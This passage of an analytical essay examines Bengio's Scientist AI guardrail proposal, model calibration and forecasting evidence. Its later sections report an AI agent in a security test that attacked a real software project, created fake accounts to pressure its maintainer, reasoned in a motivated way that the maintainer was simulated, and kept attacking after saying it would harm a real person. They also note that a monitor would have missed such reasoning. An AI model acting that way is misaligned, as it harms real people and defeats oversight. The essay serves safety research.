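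A related exchange, in the discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, concerned whether sampled networks would share the same flaw. A defender of Bengio's approach gave the example of a network that should distinguish types of tanks but learns to distinguish day from night, and said that ensembles of five networks do not help much in practice. The skeptic answered that the posterior would be full of networks with the same flaw unless the prior was different, and asked why, in that case, one would not build the prior's preference into ordinary training. The defender conceded that with a prior over ordinary networks, a Bayesian learner should behave much like a large ensemble.

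The defender's better answer to the worry about paralysis was that an AI can be unsure which of a million complete theories is true and still be sure of something they agree on. Similarly, each possible floor plan of a random building may have a probability below one in a million, yet almost all of them include a door. This answer works less well for harm if a few of the theories always predict disaster and the AI follows whichever one predicts the most harm.

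### Theories instead of weights

Bengio's proposal avoids part of this dispute because its posterior covers theories about the world, written as programs or causal graphs, rather than the weights of a network. The network generates the theories. A preference for short theories would probably prevent the failure with the black corners, since including a pixel that has never mattered takes extra bits. In the control room, the two directions of the arrow take about the same number of bits, so both theories would rightly survive.

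This is a reasonable answer, but no experiment seems to have tested it. A test would apply four methods to the same data: a posterior over causal theories, a posterior over network weights, an ensemble, and a single network. It would then compare how confident each is when it misjudges actions that don't appear in the data. The exploding game uses a posterior over theories, but its designers wrote the list of theories themselves.

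*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* questions whether the causal part can work at all, since the AI cannot run experiments to break ties like the one in the control room. A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, for instance that people are usually right when they describe causes. The objection is also less damaging to a guardrail than to a scientist, because a guardrail can keep several theories and be cautious. But the guardrail will keep blocking actions until someone runs the experiment that would distinguish between the theories.

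### How to sample theories

Bengio favors *amortized inference*, which means training a network once so that it can then approximate posterior probabilities quickly. One tool for this is the GFlowNet, a network that builds an object step by step, for example a causal graph one arrow at a time. Each finished graph has a score, which is its prior multiplied by its likelihood, and the network is trained to produce each graph in proportion to its score. If three graphs have scores of 6, 3 and 1, it should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a network trained to maximize the score could produce the first graph every time.

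The procedure resembles water running through branching pipes. The water starts at the empty graph, and each arrow that could be added is a branch. Training adjusts the branches until the flow into every partial graph equals the flow out, and the flow reaching each finished graph equals its score. The network therefore never has to add up the scores of all possible graphs, the sum that makes exact inference impossible.

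Bengio distinguishes three errors in the result. The network may get the probabilities slightly wrong, which more training can fix. It may give a bad theory too much probability. This mostly makes the AI too cautious, and checking the theory against the data can expose the mistake. Or it may give a plausible theory almost no probability. He considers this last error, a *missing mode*, the really dangerous one, because the missing theory may be the one that predicts harm.

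Sampling from the network does not reveal a missing mode. Suppose the network has lost the second graph in the example and produces the other two 86% and 14% of the time. Their ratio is still the correct six to one, so every graph it produces looks correct. If the network gives the lost graph a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of including it. Calculating that graph's score would expose the mistake, but someone would have to think of the graph first, which is difficult.

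Bengio's remedy is to also draw theories from a second generator that explores more widely, and to start with every theory in the scientific literature. He hopes the AI would then miss only theories that people have missed too. That would be a real improvement on a single network, but it would protect least when a very capable AI proposes something nobody has theorized about. He also notes that more computing power could in principle drive the errors to zero, but he doesn't say how much it would take.

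### What has worked so far

The published experiments are far smaller in scale than what Bengio proposes. In 2022, Tristan Deleu, Bengio and colleagues used a GFlowNet to sample causal graphs. Five variables allow 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to compare the network's output with the exact posterior, and the two matched well. Their larger simulations had around 20 variables, which allow more than 10^72 graphs. Bengio describes this line of work as "on a small scale".

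Edward Hu, Bengio and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in 2023. They fine-tuned models of up to about 6 billion parameters to sample hidden steps, such as a chain of reasoning between a question and its answer, in proportion to their posterior probability. The 2025 method FlowRL extended reward matching to models of up to 32 billion parameters, and it solved more mathematics problems than two standard methods that maximize reward. So the technique does scale to larger models. But varied solutions to a mathematics problem are much easier to score than varied theories about the world, because a computer can check whether each solution reaches the right answer.

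### TabPFN and the charge against maximum likelihood

Bengio also cites TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, as a step towards Bayesian neural networks. Its developers trained it on millions of simulated tables, each from a different randomly chosen causal model. Given part of a table, the network predicts the missing entries. Its training objective is an ordinary likelihood loss, the kind Bengio blames for overconfidence.

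The coin example shows why this works. If we simulate 10,000 coins, of which 9,000 are fair and 1,000 have two heads, about 1,125 of the fair coins will start with three heads, as will all 1,000 two-headed coins. The next toss will be heads for about 74% of these 2,125 coins. A network trained by maximum likelihood to predict the next toss across all the simulations will therefore learn to give heads a probability of about 74% after three heads, which is the posterior predictive probability. Its likelihood would be lower if it treated all these coins as fair or all of them as two-headed, because the simulations include both kinds.

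Bengio's argument against maximum likelihood should therefore be narrower. Overconfidence arises when training data come from one world and several theories fit all the data equally well, because nothing penalizes choosing the wrong one. If training covers many simulated worlds in which those theories make different predictions, the same loss rewards keeping all of them in consideration.

Someone has to write the simulator, which defines the prior. If it never generates worlds like the real one, the network can be confidently wrong, just as it can under maximum-likelihood training. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) tested mild mismatches, such as doubling or quadrupling a variance, and found that performance mostly fell only a little. Those were small changes to a known family of models, so the results don't show whether anyone could build an adequate simulator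 for everything that bears on catastrophic harm.

### LawZero's progress

As of late 2026, LawZero's published work is mostly theoretical. Its July announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the safety case as a mathematical framework. The only experiment on LawZero's *Research* page used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models processed a sentence, then asked them which sentence it was, and the models often answered perfectly. The result is relevant to whether an AI can tell that it is in training, but the experiment does not test whether a Scientist AI is less overconfident than an ordinary model.

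LawZero's short-term plan is to fine-tune existing language models, which is much cheaper than training a system from scratch because another company has already paid for most of the training. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* says LawZero has blue-chip backers and wants to grow quickly, but it is unclear how much of the cost of training from scratch its CAN$300 million would cover. A guardrail has to understand a proposed plan well enough to spot the danger in it, so a good one probably costs more as the agents it checks become more capable.

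Even with enough money, the system could arrive after the agents it is supposed to restrain. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that LawZero will always trail laboratories whose AI is free to explore and experiment. Bengio and his co-authors answer with "anytime preparedness", a plan to have something useful ready whether dangerous AI comes early or late. The critic likes this part, and thinks it would be practical and worthwhile to fine-tune a model to imagine what might go wrong with a request. But if dangerous agents come early, the available guardrail will be a modified language model that still imitates people and is still overconfident, which Bengio wanted to avoid by starting from scratch.

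## Measurements of language models

The first guardrails will probably be modified language models, so it matters how well these models estimate their own uncertainty. Bengio said in his December 2023 talk that language models were already confidently wrong, and he blames the training objective. Researchers can check part of this claim by measuring a model's calibration after each of its two stages of training. The first stage, pretraining, uses maximum likelihood to train the model to predict the next word. The second, post-training, turns the model into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning on its answers.

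### What each stage rewards

Suppose the word "rain" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time. The likelihood loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "rain" a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

If a word comes next 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.69 when the model assigns it a probability of 50%, 0.61 at 70%, 0.76 at 90% and 1.39 at 99%. The loss is lowest at exactly 70% and infinite at 100%, because some other word will eventually appear. Maximum likelihood therefore penalizes overconfidence severely on familiar data.

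This assumes that each training example is new to the network. A network trained on the same examples many times can memorize which ones ended in "rain". It can then lower its training loss by being certain about each one, and become overconfident on new examples.

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even on fresh examples. Suppose the model gets one point for guessing the next word correctly, and draws its guesses according to its own probabilities. Suppose also that the next word is "rain" 70% of the time and one other word 30% of the time. If the model's probabilities match these frequencies, it will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it gives "rain" 100%, it will be right 70% of the time. The model therefore earns the most reward by always guessing the likelier word, but its probabilities then no longer reflect the uncertainty about the next word.

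Developers can fix this with a different reward. They can have the model output its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 and deduct the squared difference between that number and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time then loses 0.21 points on average if it outputs 0.7, and 0.30 if it outputs 1.

### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and post-training made the match worse. The result covers only one model and one type of question, but it fits poorly with Bengio's claim about maximum likelihood, because the model was well calibrated after pretraining, the stage he blames most often. It fits better with his charge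 against reinforcement learning.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the GPT-4 comparison and explains why pretraining should tend to produce calibrated models. If the high probabilities a model assigns to statements were all too high, scaling them down would reduce its loss, and training should make such an easy improvement.

A calibrated model can still state falsehoods as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A model with one wrong theory would presumably have given the same date each time, so DeepSeek-V3 seems to have spread its probability over many dates. The false confidence came from stating one of them without a warning.

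Errors of this kind are a consequence of good calibration, as Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern in the training data would let a model work out. The 2025 paper extends the proof by comparing writing with a simpler task, telling true statements from errors. Half the statements in this task are true and half are random errors. The model sorts them by whether it gives a statement more than a certain probability. Then

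error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of true statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it sorts as true and the share of real text they make up. For birthdays the middle correction is small, because every true date has 364 false ones. If δ is also small, a model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly must make errors in nearly 20% of what it writes. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be a poor model of text, and its likelihood would be low.

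The theory also predicts that these errors will occur on facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause such errors on facts that appear more often, or on arithmetic.

Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If each wrong answer lost the model a point, guessing would raise its average score only when it was more than 50% sure. With a nine-point penalty, it would have to be more than 90% sure. They therefore propose changing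 how the main existing tests are scored, since a few extra tests for honesty would not outweigh all those that reward bluffing.

That explanation is an argument about incentives, not an experiment that isolates the effect of grading. Post-training can also help. The paper cites work in which several post-training methods reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. It also cites evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is correct, so some of the uncertainty missing from its answers may be recoverable.

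Pretrained models make errors, but their own probabilities can indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. Post-training can remove this signal. Both findings offer little evidence about Bengio's main worry, that a model will commit to one of several theories that fit the data equally well. In that case, training doesn't push the model towards a particular probability, as it does towards 70% in the rain example.

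### Evidence from forecasting

Forecasting tournaments test models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The forecasting site Metaculus runs one for bots, most of which combine a language model with a program that searches for news. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Between two equally good teams, a gap at least that large would occur about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

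The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for what happened. It is therefore closely related to the likelihood loss and penalizes confident errors just as heavily. Suppose the professionals give an event 50%, the bots give it 1%, and it happens. The bots lose 391 points on that question, which lowers their average over a hundred questions by 3.9 points. A team that trails by only 0.26 points cannot have made many such errors, unless it gained a lot on other questions.

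A tie still does not establish good calibration, because the score also depends on how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 round resolved "yes", so a bot that answered 33% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. The site also refused numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside a question's permitted range, so the bots avoided the penalty for their worst numeric errors.

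The bots depend partly on combining answers. In the spring round, the best single bot scored 4.5 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below. Metaculus's own bots query one model five times with the same question and combine the answers. Their prompt also requires the model to write one scenario that ends in "no" and another that ends in "yes" before giving a probability, which is a crude way to take two theories into account.

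Combining more forecasts does not always improve accuracy. Wilson found that in the summer round, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals. When leading models predicted football results in 2026, their predictions matched one another far more often than they matched the results, so a majority vote added nothing. Metaculus chose its ten best bots by their scores on other questions in the tournament. Nobody could choose guardrails against catastrophes that way, because there would be no past results to rank them by.

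### Rare and unfamiliar questions

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and is perfectly calibrated on all but ten. Those ten are about actions nobody has tried, and for each the model gives a 1% chance of harm when the right figure is 90%. Its average error is 0.089 percentage points, so it would score as excellent on any ordinary test.

A direct test needs many risky cases with known outcomes. If a model assigns each of 300 actions a near-zero probability of harm, and none of them causes harm, the true risk could still be 1% per action, since 300 such actions would all be harmless about 5% of the time. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 actions without harm. The result applies only to actions like those tested.

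Human forecasts show a similar weakness. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some very important areas.

A guardrail also has to answer conditional questions about the effects of an action, such as "If the agent runs this program, will it hurt someone?" These differ from unconditional forecasting questions such as "Will this company deliver 400,000 cars?" *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AIs of about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI still trails the best human forecasters.

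A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. A bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then persist, so a forecaster can correctly expect a bad economy if the opposition wins, even without believing that the opposition would cause it. The control-room log has the same problem. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and replay the rest. These replays would show whether a model can predict the effects of an intervention, which is much closer to the evidence Bengio needs than ordinary forecasting scores are.

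Forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress, which is an unfamiliar subject. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. AI has since solved one. One surprise proves little, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, but Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

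### An agent that attacked a real project

These measurements matter for safety only if overconfidence causes an AI to act harmfully. An incident in July 2026 gives evidence for and against this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, with the company's usual cyber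 safeguards switched off.

Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. When AISI researchers later asked why, one reason it often gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a real programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. If the file is equally likely whether the maintainer is real or simulated, it should not change the odds of either. Mythos 5 treated it as proof that the maintainer was simulated, which at first sight is the overconfidence Bengio warned about.

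Bengio's account gives no reason for the errors to favor either side. Yet the investigators listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often as it got further into the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the job, but they lack the training data to confirm it. If they are right, the false belief came from what training rewarded, and a tie between theories only made it possible.

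In other runs the model's judgment was correct and it attacked anyway. The investigators replayed the incident without internet access, adding up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With about four clarifications, when asked separately, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the notes also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

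Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behavior in only three models. The direct question may also prompt a thought that doesn't come up during the task, since the models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

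These answers were statements, not probabilities, so they do not measure calibration. But they show that an agent can correctly say an action is harmful and still take it. More accurate beliefs would not have stopped Mythos 5 in those replays. This supports Bengio and his colleagues' 2026 view that unintended goals are the root of the danger more than it supports his original emphasis on overconfidence.

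### What a separate guardrail would change

Bengio reasonably replies that a separate guardrail would block the action whatever the agent's goals. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system that honestly predicts what agents will do from an agent whose predictions serve a purpose. In the replays with many clarifications, it would have been enough to ask whether the attack would harm a real person and to stop if the answer was yes. The guardrail would not need to be certain that the maintainer was real. If it gave a 90% chance that the maintainer was simulated, the remaining 10% chance that the maintainer was real would still be ten times a 1% limit.

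The reply is weaker for the original incident, because Mythos 5 often gave the wrong answer about harm with few clarifications. A guardrail made from the same model might have let the attack through. Most of the other models in the study consistently said that the attack would harm a real person, so a different model would probably have been a better guardrail, even though several of those models also attacked when they were the agent.

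The guardrail also must not assume that the agent's claims are true. After a similar incident at Anthropic, the company concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the behavior, because the agent's invalid reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Bengio's distinction between "X is true" and "somebody wrote X" addresses this problem, since a Scientist AI should treat an agent's claim that its target is simulated only as a fact about what the agent said.

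According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the system would also report how confident it is in its probability estimate, which could help in cases unlike its training data. But a guardrail built by fine-tuning an existing model might inherit the tendency the AISI investigators suspect, which is to believe whatever allows the task to continue. Developers would have to test for that tendency separately, since a model can have it and still forecast elections and car sales very well.
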